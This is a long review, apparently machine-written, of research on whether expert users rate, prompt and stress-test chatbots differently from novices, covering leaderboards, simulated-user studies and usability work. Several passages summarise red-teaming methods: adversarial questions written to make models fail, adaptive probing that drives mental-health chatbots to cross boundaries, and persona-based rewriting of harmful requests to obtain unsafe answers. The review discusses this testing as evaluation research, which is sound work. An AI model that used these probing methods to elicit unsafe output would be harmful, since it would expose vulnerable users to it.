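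Data from Scale also show that professionals' preferences differ from other people's. Gu and colleagues analysed 108,176 side-by-side comparisons and found that a statistical model explained the votes better when it included the user's profession, even after they controlled for the topic of the prompt. In coding, software engineers favoured the Claude 4.5 models more than other users did. This difference could come from the questions instead of the voters' judgement, because an engineer and an accountant will ask different questions about code. Showing both groups the same pairs of answers would separate the two explanations.

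The rankings and the way Arena collects prompts have both changed since December 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), votes from some ordinary one-to-one chats have counted toward the rankings since May 2026. Arena turns these chats into comparisons partway through, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder. If general prompts are now more like expert ones, the difference between the two rankings may have shrunk for reasons unrelated to the models.

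Filters other than the expert one also separate Opus 4.5 from Grok 4.1. In the creative-writing ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Opus 4.5 was 33rd and Grok 4.1 was 80th. These ranks come from a year after the earlier ratings, so the two aren't exactly comparable. Still, two models that look equal on average can differ on many kinds of prompt, so a difference on expert prompts may have little to do with expertise.

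### Experiments with a fixed answer key

Tests with an answer key avoid the problem of changing judges because every model is graded against the same key. Two experiments from 2021 used such tests to study whether expert involvement makes questions harder. The models are now obsolete, so the effect sizes are of historical interest, but the designs suit this question better than anything on Arena.

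In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Paid online workers wrote the test items. In one condition, they had no help from linguists. In another, linguists examined the items as they came in and set new constraints on the next round to fill gaps they had noticed. A third condition also let the linguists and workers talk in a chatroom.

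Models' accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower on items written with the linguists' involvement. Badly written items with wrong answers in the key would also lower accuracy, but the quality of these items was no worse. The chatroom made no measurable difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the linguists' analysis of the items and the resulting constraints rather than from personal contact with the writers.

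In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data Collection Tasks?*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned online workers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions. Some workers only wrote questions, and others also had to explain them. In the remaining two conditions, workers received training and feedback over several rounds, and only those whose questions were judged good enough continued. The judges were experts in one of these conditions and fellow online workers in the second.

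Only the expert judgements made the questions reliably harder. On questions where all the human checkers agreed on the answer, the gap between human and model accuracy was on average twice as large with expert judgements as it was for workers who simply wrote questions. Comparing models with people helps because a question that everyone gets wrong may just be unclear. The two feedback conditions followed the same steps, so extra rounds and attention can't explain the difference between them.

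These experiments come closest to showing that expertise can make questions harder. They don't quite show that experts ask harder questions, because the experts guided other people instead of writing the questions themselves. In the second experiment, the experts also decided which writers could continue, so part of the effect may come from selecting good writers. Their expertise was in language and test design, whereas a cardiologist who tries a chatbot knows cardiology and may know nothing about writing test questions.

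### Questions written to make models fail

Experts can write questions that defeat a model when they try to. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Trick Me If You Can*, asked trivia enthusiasts to write questions for Quizbowl, a competition in which players answer from a series of clues. As they typed, the writers could see a model's guesses and the words that had most influenced those guesses. If a phrase gave the answer away to the model, they could replace it with a clue that a person would still understand.

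In live matches between people and computers, the questions seemed ordinary to the human players, but the computer systems consistently failed to answer them. Because the questions had definite answers, this is good evidence that they were hard for the systems. It is less clear how much the writers' expertise contributed. They needed to know plenty of trivia to find alternative clues, but they also had a display showing what the model was relying on, which few experts have when they use a chatbot at work. No group of novice writers was given the same display for comparison.

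*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) did something similar in mental health. After professionals had evaluated models' answers to real patients' questions, the researchers collected 120 new questions from professionals, each designed to provoke a particular kind of failure, such as recommending a specific medication. The models failed on these questions, and different models were prone to different failures.

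Here the professionals used their knowledge of what goes wrong in counselling to decide what to look for, which a layperson would find hard to do. But their questions targeted known weaknesses, so treating them as typical of what professionals ask would overstate how often models fail. Keeping only the questions that a model fails distorts the result further. A useful comparison would be to give laypeople the same list of failures and have them write questions too. If their questions worked just as well, the professionals' main contribution would have been the list.

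## Why expert users can get better results

Experts can write questions that a model gets wrong, but their knowledge can also help it succeed. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) describes a session in which a simulated user wanted a coding assistant to let a program save its dates as text. The assistant added an option that always produced the same date format, then added a choice of formats when the user asked for one. The user mentioned only in the third message that the program still rejected a setting named "pattern", and the assistant then fixed the problem. Each of the first two changes did what the user had asked for so far. A user who had named the setting at the start might have needed one message instead of three.

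This is the clarity effect. People who know a subject tend to know which details matter and what to call them, so the system has less to guess. The effect pulls against the two that lower experts' scores. If we ignore interactions, the gap between novices' and experts' average scores is

$$M_N-M_E=h+s-c,$$

where $h$ is what experts lose by bringing harder problems, $s$ is what they take off by judging more strictly, and $c$ is what they gain by making clearer requests. Jung and Na's gap of 0.03 could mean that harder problems and stricter judging cost 0.03 and clarity added nothing. It could also mean that they cost 0.10 and clarity won back 0.07. Blind rescoring can't tell these apart, because the difficulty of a problem and the clarity of the request are both part of the conversation that the judge reads. At best, it measures $h-c$.

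### Changing the user but keeping the task

To see how much a user's clarity matters, we can keep the task the same and change only the user. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) did this with models acting as assistants that change flights, handle shop orders, send messages and set reminders. GPT-4.1 played the user, either as an expert or as a non-expert. The instructions for each task stayed the same, so the simulated experts couldn't choose harder problems. GPT-4.1 also judged the conversations against a checklist of goals, such as cancelling a particular reservation. The checklist was the same for both kinds of user.

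One of their measures gives higher scores for earlier progress. Suppose an assistant has two goals and at most four turns. If it achieves both goals in the first turn, it scores 1. If it achieves one in the second turn and the other in the fourth, its progress after each turn is 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and it scores 0.5, even though it also finished the task.

On every set of tasks, every model made slower progress with the non-expert. The largest gap on the easy airline tasks was for Mistral Nemo, which scored 0.97 with the expert and 0.67 with the non-expert. (There seem to have been only five easy tasks, since every success rate on them is a multiple of 0.2.) The full airline set had 21 tasks, and each model attempted each task 20 times with each user. In this table, the expert's figure comes first:

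| Model | Early progress (best of 20) | Average final progress | Tasks finished at least once in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 / 0.66 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.62 / 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.87 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.86 / 0.38 |
| Mistral Large | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.86 / 0.76 |

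The last column shows no consistent advantage for the expert, and on the easy tasks five of the six models did equally well with both users by this measure. But finishing once in 20 attempts is a very lenient test. If an assistant finishes a task 20% of the time with one user and 40% with another, and the attempts are independent, it will finish at least once in 20 attempts about 99% of the time with either. A person normally has one conversation about a problem, so the middle column better reflects what they would experience. In that column, the expert's average lead is about 0.09, or 0.04 without Mistral Nemo.

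A few results favour the non-expert. GPT-4o made more progress on average with the non-expert on the easy airline tasks (0.86 against 0.79), and Mistral Nemo finished more of the messaging and reminder tasks at least once (92% against 84%). Chong and colleagues found cases in which the expert put everything into the first message, which was too much for the assistant, and it began to make things up. The assistant did better when the non-expert gave the same information a little at a time. The expert was simulated, and its prompt said not to give all the instructions at once, so some of these failures came from the simulation not following its prompt, though a real expert could easily make the same mistake.

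### A gap partly written into the prompt

Chong and colleagues prompted the non-expert to always leave out key details and supply them only when the assistant asked. A user who withholds details needs more turns, so a lower score for early progress is almost guaranteed. The experiment shows the effect of missing details, but not how often real novices leave them out. The prompt described the expert as someone who understood the assistant and the goal, but gave it no special knowledge of air travel, so this expertise is closer to experience with chatbots than to domain knowledge.

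The gap also depended on which model played the user. With GPT-4.1 as the assistant, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the user reduced the gap in early progress on the full airline set from 0.17 to 0.02. Average progress with GPT-5 as the user was slightly better for the non-expert (0.73 against 0.71). Chong and colleagues suggest that a more capable model behaves more like an expert even when prompted to act as a non-expert. This fits the reading test in which models playing ten-year-olds answered almost everything correctly. Jung and Na's simulated novices may also have been clearer than real ones, which would have made the effect of clarity look smaller.

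### Clear users and current coding agents

The assistants in that experiment are now old, and newer ones might cope better with unclear requests. Wu and colleagues tested recent coding agents, which edit and run a project's code themselves, with two simulated users on the same 50 bugs. One user always described the symptom clearly and suggested a correct cause. The other varied from turn to turn and could be vague or blame the wrong part of the program, in proportions taken from real sessions with a commercial coding assistant. Wu and colleagues mostly judged the fixes by running the program's tests, so a user's standards hardly affected the result.

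The score gives more credit for earlier fixes. With a limit of five turns, an agent gets 1 for a fix in the first turn, 0.6 for one in the third and 0 if it never succeeds. Three of the four agents did better with the clear user: GPT-6-Astra scored 0.656 versus 0.580, DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash 0.628 versus 0.562, and Claude Opus 5 0.688 versus 0.668. Kimi-K3 did worse, scoring 0.428 versus 0.470. Clarity still seems to help some strong systems, though these differences are small for a sample of 50 tasks.

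Wu and colleagues also compared bugs whose opening message described the symptom clearly with bugs whose opening message was vague. Ten of eleven agents scored higher on the clear ones, and the gap was largest for Claude Fable 5.1 (0.656 against 0.388). But only 17 bugs had vague openings, and those bugs may have been harder to fix anyway. The exception, DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, scored lower on bugs with clear openings, although it did better with the clear user when the bugs were the same.

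The real sessions are also a reason not to equate expertise with clarity. The people in them were developing software, so most presumably knew how to program. Yet only 19% of the 13,530 sessions that changed code opened with both a clear symptom and a correct idea of the cause. Another 53% opened with a clear symptom but no suggested cause. People who know their field still write hurried messages, and they often ask for help because they don't know what has gone wrong.

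### How harder requests can hide an advantage

In *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026), Khedar, Eshita and colleagues at PayPal varied the user and the phrasing separately, using simulated customers with problems such as disputed payments. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the assistant achieved the customer's goal, according to a model judge.

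| Phrasing of the request | Tech-savvy customer | Error-prone customer | Budget-conscious customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 72.1 | 61.2 | 58.4 |
| Medium | 68.3 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| Complex | 61.5 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Vague | 54.8 | 36.5 | 39.1 |

The tech-savvy customer had the highest success rate with every kind of phrasing, and was 10.9 points ahead of the error-prone one on simple requests. But suppose the tech-savvy customer sends only complex requests and the error-prone one sends only simple ones. Their success rates would then be 61.5% and 61.2%, and a researcher who compared only these two averages might conclude that knowing about technology makes no difference.

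Other mixtures of requests would exaggerate the advantage. If the tech-savvy customer's requests were half simple and half complex, and the error-prone customer's were half simple and half vague, their success rates would be 66.8% and about 48.9%, a gap of about 18 points. Whether experts get better results therefore depends heavily on the kinds of requests each group tends to send.

"Complex" here describes how a request is phrased, not whether it needs specialist knowledge. A simple request has three to eight words, such as "Dispute this charge". A complex one has 15 to 30. In Khedar and colleagues' example, the customer gives the date of a purchase, reports that it never arrived and asks for a refund. The assistant did worse with the complex request even though it contains more detail, perhaps because the short request names the action to take, while the assistant has to work it out from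 the longer one. If so, adding detail helps only when it makes the goal easier to identify.

Vague requests, such as "something's not right with my account", avoid technical vocabulary. They lowered success by 17 to 25 points compared with simple requests. (The paper's summary gives a drop of 15 to 18 points, which doesn't match its table.) The tech-savvy customer's lead over the error-prone one also grew to 18 points, perhaps because the tech-savvy customer was better at supplying missing details when the assistant asked for them.

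Khedar and colleagues also gave these personas different levels of patience, politeness and willingness to follow procedures, so some of the advantage may come from being easy to deal with. The customer's mood may have affected the judge too. When one persona disputed a charge instead of paying for something, its instructions made it more frustrated, and the judge rated the assistant's communication 0.8 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10. Khedar and colleagues say that the assistant communicated no worse and the customer was harder to satisfy. If they are right, this is the same problem that could have affected Jung and Na's blind judge. People haven't yet checked how realistic these simulated customers are.

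### Short questions and confusing ones

Leaving out details can be dangerous when someone asks about their health. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote 2,075 messages from imaginary people asking about mental health, and Llama 3.3, now an old model, answered them. Human annotators found that 6.5% of the answers contained false or invented content and 13.2% lacked guidance that mattered clinically or for safety.

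Ni and colleagues then paired messages that had led to failures with very similar ones that hadn't. The messages that led to failures were often short questions that left too much open, such as "How long does depression last?" The suggested improvement was to ask about a depressive episode and specify who was having it. GPT-4o compared the pairs and rated ambiguity as the most serious problem, at about 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 3. Fewer than half of the messages that led to invented content had a close enough match to include, and only a quarter of those that led to omissions did. We therefore can't assume the rest failed for the same reason.

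Longer descriptions can also be less clear, which may explain an apparently conflicting result from a separate comparison, matched on the person's background, the topic and the tone. The part of the message describing the person's situation averaged 21.6 words when the answer omitted something important and 12.9 words when it didn't. The descriptions that led to omissions contained more ambiguous pronouns and more expressions of doubt. They also had about twice the density of medical terms, so technical vocabulary didn't guarantee a good answer. Perhaps some of these questions were harder. A filter that selects for expert language, like the one behind Arena Expert, could collect a mix of clear, hard and confusing requests.

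Systems might also give worse answers to people who seem less educated, however clearly they write. This would give experts a further advantage, separate from the clarity of their writing. Ni and colleagues found no significant difference by the person's stated background, which could include their level of education, but their test was weak. Each background detail whose frequency they report appeared in less than 3% of the messages, so even the larger comparison, with 135 pairs, would include only a few examples of each. And because GPT-4o wrote all the messages, they probably didn't resemble the writing of people with little schooling.

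### What people thought of their own answers

If experts get better answers by making clearer requests, we might expect them to be more satisfied. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) asked 40 students to use a chatbot to research topics in chemistry, computer science and business. A student could be knowledgeable about one topic and a novice in another, so the expert and novice groups were less likely to differ only in personality. Students who rated their own expertise higher also did better in a quiz after the task.

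The novices rated the chatbot's helpfulness at 5.8 out of 7, and the most knowledgeable group rated it at 6.4. This small difference fits the clarity effect, but the task may also have been easier for people who already knew the subject. When asked whether the information suited their level, the most knowledgeable group gave the lowest rating, 3.2, compared with 4.2 from the novices and 5.8 from the beginners. An expert can evidently find a chatbot useful and still think it explains things at the wrong level, so whether expertise raises or lowers scores may depend on which question the researchers ask.

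Later, 16 of the students rated newly generated answers to 522 of their earlier queries. Satisfaction was similar for novice queries (3.60 out of 5) and expert ones (3.52), though the comparison is imprecise because there were only 25 expert queries. Either expertise made little difference, or clearer requests roughly offset stricter judging and harder questions. When the model received the student's self-reported level and advice on writing for it, satisfaction rose to 4.08 for novice queries and 4.28 for expert ones. Apparently, the experts' wording alone hadn't been enough to get them the kind of answer they wanted.

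*Speaking the Right Language* looks at the same problem in 25,033 conversations with Bing Copilot. GPT-4-Turbo rated the expertise of both the user and Copilot's answers, and a language model estimated how satisfied the user was. Most answers (77%) were at one of the top two levels, and estimated satisfaction was generally higher for these answers, whatever the user's level. When the user was one level more expert than the answer, the average satisfaction score was negative. The relationship was clearer for complex tasks (a correlation of −0.29) and almost absent for simple ones (−0.04).

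This suggests that experts are dissatisfied when a chatbot answers them as if they were beginners, which would lower their scores, but it doesn't show that experts get better answers. Even the link to expertise is uncertain. Users at every level tended to be less satisfied with less expert answers, and any answer below the user's level is also below the top level, so some of the drop in satisfaction may come from poor answers and have little to do with the user's expertise.

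### Laypeople, doctors and the limits of knowledge

Bean and colleagues' medical study is the clearest case of people getting poor results from a capable system. Among its 1,298 lay participants, those who used a language model were no better than a control group without one at deciding what kind of care to seek, and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. One reason was that they left out information the model needed. A doctor would probably have known which symptoms to mention.

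But knowing medicine may not be enough to benefit from a model. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians either a language model or conventional resources. The model did well by itself, but access to it didn't significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The trial was small, and physicians have less room to improve than laypeople. Still, a user has to ask a clear question, recognise a good suggestion and act on it.

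### When clarity should outweigh difficulty

A simple model shows how the two effects compete. Let $a$ be the chance that a system solves a problem once it has all the necessary details, and let $r$ be the chance that it gets them. If it always fails without them, its success rate is $a \times r$. Experts then do worse than novices only if

$$\frac{a_E}{a_N}<\frac{r_N}{r_E}.$$

Bean and colleagues' results suggest a rough value for $r_N$. The models named a relevant condition only about 70% to 77% as often in conversations with laypeople as when they had the full text, though missing details may not explain the whole drop. If novices supply the necessary details 70% of the time and experts 95% of the time, the ratio on the right is 0.74. When the system can solve 90% of the novices' problems, the experts will do worse only if their problems are hard enough that it can solve fewer than about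 66% of them.

Now suppose that the assistant gets better at asking for missing details and obtains them from novices 90% of the time. Experts will then score lower than novices if the assistant can solve fewer than about 85% of the experts' problems. Better questions from the assistant could therefore make experts' scores look worse relative to novices', even though the experts' own results are no worse than before.

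Clarity should matter most when the system could easily solve a problem if it had certain facts that only the user knows, such as an error code, a date or a symptom, but rarely asks for them. Technical support is often like this, as in Jung and Na's example of service timeouts. Difficulty should matter more when the question already contains everything the system needs, as with a mathematical proof, or when experts bring their own problems that are near the limit of what the system can do.

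When everyone gets the same tasks, experts' clearer requests should therefore lead them to give higher scores, yet Jung and Na's experts gave slightly lower ones. If that gap is real, stricter judging or more demanding follow-up questions must have more than offset any advantage from clearer requests. Researchers could estimate that advantage by having experts add the missing details to novices' requests without changing the problem, and running both versions. The same judges would score the answers to both without knowing which request had been improved.

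## Whether experts find kinds of failure that novices miss

Experts and novices could give a system the same average score if experts' clearer requests offset their harder questions and stricter judging. The experts could still be the better testers, because an average doesn't show which kinds of failure lowered it. For example, an expert might find that a medical chatbot confuses two similar drugs, while a novice finds only that it rambles.

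A higher failure count alone doesn't show that experts find kinds of failure that novices miss. If ten experts and ten novices each hold one conversation with the same assistant, the experts might record 30 failures and the novices 15. If both groups' failures fall into the same five categories, the experts have found twice as many failures per session but no new kinds.

To test whether experts find kinds of failure that novices miss, we have to count the categories that only one group found. Each group's total isn't enough, because it doesn't show how far the two lists overlap. Suppose the experts' failures fall into eight categories and the novices' into five. If the experts' list includes all five of the novices' categories, experts alone found three kinds of failure and novices alone found none. If the lists have nothing in common, a developer who relied only on experts would miss five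 kinds.

### 114 categories and 60

Jung and Na report that their expert agents found 114 categories of issue and their novice agents 60. The share of high-impact findings was almost the same at every level of expertise, between 52% and 54%. So the expert agents found more kinds of issue, but their findings were only about as likely to be serious as the novices'.

Jung and Na don't define what counts as a category. In the diary, an agent gives each observation one of five labels (functionality, accuracy, helpfulness, clarity or safety), so the 114 categories must be finer than these labels. They may be clusters of similar observations, or short descriptions that a model wrote for each issue. If they are descriptions, a model playing an expert could produce more categories just by using a larger vocabulary.

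Jung and Na also don't report how many of the novices' 60 categories are among the experts' 114. Because the experts' list is longer, it must contain at least 54 categories that the novices' list lacks. If the lists share 30 categories, for example, experts alone found 84 and novices alone found 30.

Some of the novices' categories are probably unique to novices. In the diary example about the access error, the student complained that the reply lacked educational context, which the chief technology officer had no reason to raise. Novices are also more likely to expose failures caused by unclear requests, such as an assistant guessing instead of asking for clarification.

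### How merging affects the count

Agents often describe the same problem in different words, so counting every observation would overstate how many problems a panel has found. To study how discoveries grow with the size of the panel, Jung and Na turned each observation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A program then merged groups of observations when the average similarity between their members was at least 0.65, where 1 is the maximum. With 32 agents, merging lowered the count by 75%.

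The threshold of 0.65 affects the count because a higher one would leave more findings separate. Jung and Na chose it after inspecting the clusters, and they acknowledge that it sometimes merges related but distinct issues. They argue that this makes their count conservative, since merging too much can only lower it.

That is true of a single count, but a comparison can still be wrong if merging affects one group more than the other. Suppose an assistant gives generic advice about an access error and about a timeout. The expert complains that it ignored access rights in the first case and connection limits in the second, while the novice writes "too general" both times. The program may well count two findings for the expert and one for the novice, although the assistant failed in the same way each time. If the findings behind the figures of 114 and 60 were merged this way, part of the gap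 could come from how specifically the agents write.

### The curve of discoveries

After merging, the number of distinct findings, $F$, grew with the number of agents, $N$, roughly as

$$F = 7.8 \times N^{0.69}.$$

One agent finds about 8 problems, eight agents find about 33, and 32 agents find about 85. The number of problems grows roughly as the number of agents raised to the power 0.69, so doubling the number of agents yields about 61% more problems ($2^{0.69} \approx 1.61$). The exponent would be 1 if every agent found as many new problems as the one before, and 0 if later agents found nothing new. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.90 across the thresholds that Jung and Na tried.

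Jung and Na found that about 53% of findings were high-impact at every panel size. They suggest that small panels find the critical problems and larger ones add unusual cases, but then the high-impact share should fall as the panel grows. It seems more likely that small panels find the common failures and larger panels add rare ones, which are about as likely to be serious.

The curve and the 114 categories can't be counts of the same thing, since the curve reaches only about 85 findings for the whole panel. The curve probably describes a typical task, because 85 findings would have been about 340 observations before merging, or 11 per agent, which is close to the 13 or so that agents in the small ablation recorded in a single session. The 114 categories presumably cover all 15 tasks.

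If categories grow with panel size in a similar way, we can estimate how much the experts gained from being more numerous. There were eight experts and seven novices, so the experts should have found

$$\left(\frac{8}{7}\right)^{0.69} \approx 1.10$$

times as many categories even if they were no better at it. That would be about 66 categories, and the experts' 114 is still 1.7 times as many. With the lowest and highest exponents, the remaining ratio is 1.8 and 1.7, so the choice of threshold makes little difference here.

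By the same reasoning, about 18 novices would find as many categories as the eight experts. Jung and Na don't report how many categories their 17 intermediates found, which would be a useful check. If intermediates were no better than novices, we would expect them to find about 111, almost as many as the experts.

### Comparing groups at equal effort

Ecologists often have to compare places they haven't searched equally thoroughly. They will usually find more species in a week in one forest than in a day in another, even if the two forests have the same number of species. *Rarefaction* corrects for this by calculating how many species they would have found, on average, if the longer search had been as short as the other.

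The same calculation works for evaluators. Suppose that $k$ out of $K$ evaluators found a certain category. If we pick $m$ of the $K$ at random, the chance that at least one of them found it is

$$1-\binom{K-k}{m}\bigg/\binom{K}{m}.$$

Adding up these chances over all the categories gives the number that $m$ evaluators would find on average.

We don't know how many experts found each of the 114 categories. In the worst case, each was found by only one expert, and dropping one of the eight experts at random would remove an eighth of the categories on average. That would leave about 100, still about 1.7 times the novices' 60, and any overlap between experts would leave more. The extra expert therefore can't explain most of the gap, and this result doesn't depend on the curve.

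Even with equal numbers of agents, the groups may differ in effort. Conversations vary in length, and the expert personas are more conscientious on average, so they may record more observations per session. Jung and Na don't report the number of observations at each level of expertise. If the experts recorded many more, comparing equal numbers of observations would be fairer and could shrink the gap considerably.

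The number of observations also depends heavily on who judges the conversation. When Jung and Na used weaker models for scoring but kept the same model playing the user, observations fell from 13.2 to 7.7 per session. Using a weaker model to play the user lowered the number only to 10.7. The baseline comes from a smaller set of agents, so the comparison is rough. Experts' lists may therefore be longer partly because experts notice more in similar conversations.

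### Categories that one group finds by luck

Novices may be able to find a category of failure even when only experts have found it so far. If there were 100 rare categories, each with a 1% chance of appearing in any session, whether run by an expert or a novice, experts would find about 70 in 120 sessions and novices about 65 in 105 sessions. About 24 categories would appear only on the experts' list and about 20 only on the novices' list, even though the two groups are equally good at finding them.

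The number of categories that only novices found is therefore a useful benchmark. If experts alone found 84 categories and novices alone found 30, luck would be a poor explanation for the difference. Luck would also poorly explain a gap as large as 114 to 60, but it could still account for many of the individual categories on the experts' list.

Coverage is harder to measure than the length of a list, because nobody knows how many categories of failure a system has in total. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a similar problem, that of estimating how many different meanings a model's answers could have after seeing only some of them. One solution comes from work on unseen species. The *Good–Turing* estimate of coverage is

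$$\hat{C}=1-\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of categories observed only once. If most categories have turned up only once, many others probably haven't turned up at all. Dividing the number of categories found by $\hat{C}$ gives an estimate of the total, which tends to be too low when some categories are much rarer than others.

Suppose that each group recorded 300 observations. The novices' observations fall into 60 categories, 30 of them seen only once, so their estimated coverage is 90% and the estimated total is 67 categories. The experts' observations fall into 114 categories, 90 of them seen only once, so their estimated coverage is 70% and the estimated total is 163. (The numbers of observations and of categories seen once are invented.) The experts have found more categories than the novices and also have more left to find. The novices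 have found nearly all the categories that novices' conversations can reveal, but at most 37% of the 163 that experts' conversations could reveal.

### What usability testers found

Usability research has much better data on this question. In Nielsen's 1992 study, all the evaluators read the same printed dialogue, in which a customer of an automated telephone bank tried to transfer $1,000. The dialogue contained 16 problems. The novices were computer science students with no training in interface design, while the "double" specialists knew both usability and telephone systems.

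| Evaluators | Number of people | Average share found by one person | Found by the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 31 | 22% | 15 of 16 |
| Usability specialists | 19 | 41% | 16 of 16 |
| Double specialists | 14 | 60% | 16 of 16 |

The individual differences are large, but the novices as a group missed only one problem, a minor one in which the system used both "enter" and "press" for the same action. More than half of the novices found each of the three problems that Nielsen considered catastrophic. Here the specialists' advantage was almost entirely in finding the same problems more often.

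The whole-group figures overstate the novices' relative performance because there were more of them. Random groups of 14 drawn from the 31 novices, to match the number of double specialists, would find an average of about 12 of the 16 problems. Nielsen similarly compared many random groups of each size. Five novices found 51% of the problems on average, while two or three double specialists found between 81% and 90%.

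Knowledge of telephone systems helped most in finding problems specific to telephones. For example, the system read out the number to press before saying what it was for, so callers had to remember each number until they knew whether they wanted it. Only 3% of the novices and 11% of the ordinary usability specialists noticed this, compared with 71% of the double specialists. The 3% was one student, and without that student this might have looked like a problem that only experts could find.

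The answer also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. The 16 problems break seven design principles, and only the problem with "enter" and "press", which the novices missed, breaks the principle of consistency. The novices therefore missed one minor problem if we count problems individually, but a whole category if we group them by principle.

Nielsen's study was in effect a fixed-answer evaluation, so it can't rule out that experts who made their own phone calls would have run into problems that novices never did.

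Two later studies looked at work-domain experts, who know the work that a program supports but aren't usability specialists. In *Work-domain experts as evaluators* (2007), such experts inspected three applications and reported fewer problems and suggestions than usability specialists did. But the items they reported were more severe on average, and developers gave them higher priority.

Følstad, Anda and Sjøberg (2008), in *Usability Inspection*, compared 15 work-domain experts with 12 usability experts, using tests with real users as the standard. The work-domain experts' findings were just as valid but less thorough, and it took about two of them to match one usability expert. Neither study included novices, but they suggest that people who know a field may produce a shorter but more useful list than skilled testers. With Jung and Na's agents, by contrast, the experts had the longer list,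 and their findings were no more serious.

Simulated experts may also be a poor substitute for human ones here. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025), GPT-4o found only 14 (21%) of the 66 problems that human experts had found in the same system. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better.

### When pressing harder narrows the search

An expert who notices a weak answer may keep asking about it, which could expose a failure more quickly but leave less time to look for others. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, compared these two ways of testing by having GPT-5.2 play 50 invented patients who sought mental health support from DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. GPT-5.2 also judged when a model crossed a boundary, for example by promising that everything would be fine or by taking on the role of a therapist.

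In *static progression*, the patient followed a planned series of increasingly difficult topics, whatever the model replied. In *adaptive probing*, the patient looked for signs of weakness in each reply and pressed on them. The two methods were about equally likely to produce a breach within 20 turns (87.3% of static conversations and 88% of adaptive ones), but adaptive probing produced one in 4.64 turns on average, compared with 9.21 for static progression.

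For patients with the same condition, static progression usually produced a wider range of failures, while adaptive probing tended to produce mostly one kind. With patients who had substance use disorders, for example, the chatbot encouraged the patient to depend on it in every breach under adaptive probing. If experts probe adaptively, they may find more failures of one kind but fewer kinds of failure overall.

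Across all patients combined, however, adaptive probing was less concentrated on the most common failure, false reassurance, which made up 48.5% of breaches, compared with 56.5% under static progression. Both results can be true, because if one patient always draws out false promises and another always draws out claims to be a therapist, each conversation is predictable but the two together give an even mix. A varied group of experts might therefore cover a wide range of failures even if each expert finds only a narrow range.

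The design also doesn't clearly favour either method. Each conversation ended at its first breach, so no patient could go on to find another kind of failure in it. But adaptive probing took about half as many turns, and a tester could use the time saved to start a new conversation on another subject. Cheng and colleagues didn't give their adaptive patients any expertise, so the results apply to experts only if experts press on weak answers more than novices do.

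There is slight evidence of a similar trade-off in deliberate attacks. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests in the style of either a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user. The expert personas were usually better at getting unsafe answers, while the ordinary-user personas generally produced more varied requests. But this variety was in the wording, so we can infer little from it about how many kinds of failure the requests exposed.

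### Clinicians who tested chatbots

The most direct test would be to give the same chatbot to experts and novices and compare the kinds of failure they find. No published study seems to have done this. Clinicians have looked for failures in chatbots at several events, but they worked on the same teams as non-clinicians.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 workshop where 46 people worked in 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. In about two hours they found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. The organisers then drew up categories to fit these findings. Balazadeh and colleagues argue that clinicians can identify weaknesses that developers without clinical training may not recognise. This is plausible, but because the groups were mixed, we can't tell from the results who found what.

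Some of these failures apparently took little medical knowledge to spot. One participant uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o reported a significant improvement. Anyone who knew the images were identical could see the mistake. GPT-4o also recommended a knee replacement for a patient who probably had sciatica or another condition that the operation wouldn't help, a mistake that a layperson would be unlikely to notice. Only one failure was in the category for rare diseases and complex cases that need deep specialist knowledge, while hallucinations and misread images accounted for six each.

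*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger event with 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals, also in mixed teams. The teams put 376 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT, and 20.1% of the answers were inappropriate. Chang and colleagues sorted the failures into four broad categories: safety, privacy, hallucinations and bias. Even if experts and novices had worked in separate teams, these categories would probably have been too broad to show any difference in the kinds of failure they found, because both groups would soon have found all four.

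The comparison may be missing partly because the people who test language models rarely work with experts in other subjects. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), none of the 22 people interviewed had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether domain experts, experienced red-teamers, crowdworkers or members of the public did the testing. Comparing these studies would be unreliable because they also differ in the systems tested and the instructions given.

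### Failures that novices meet but don't notice

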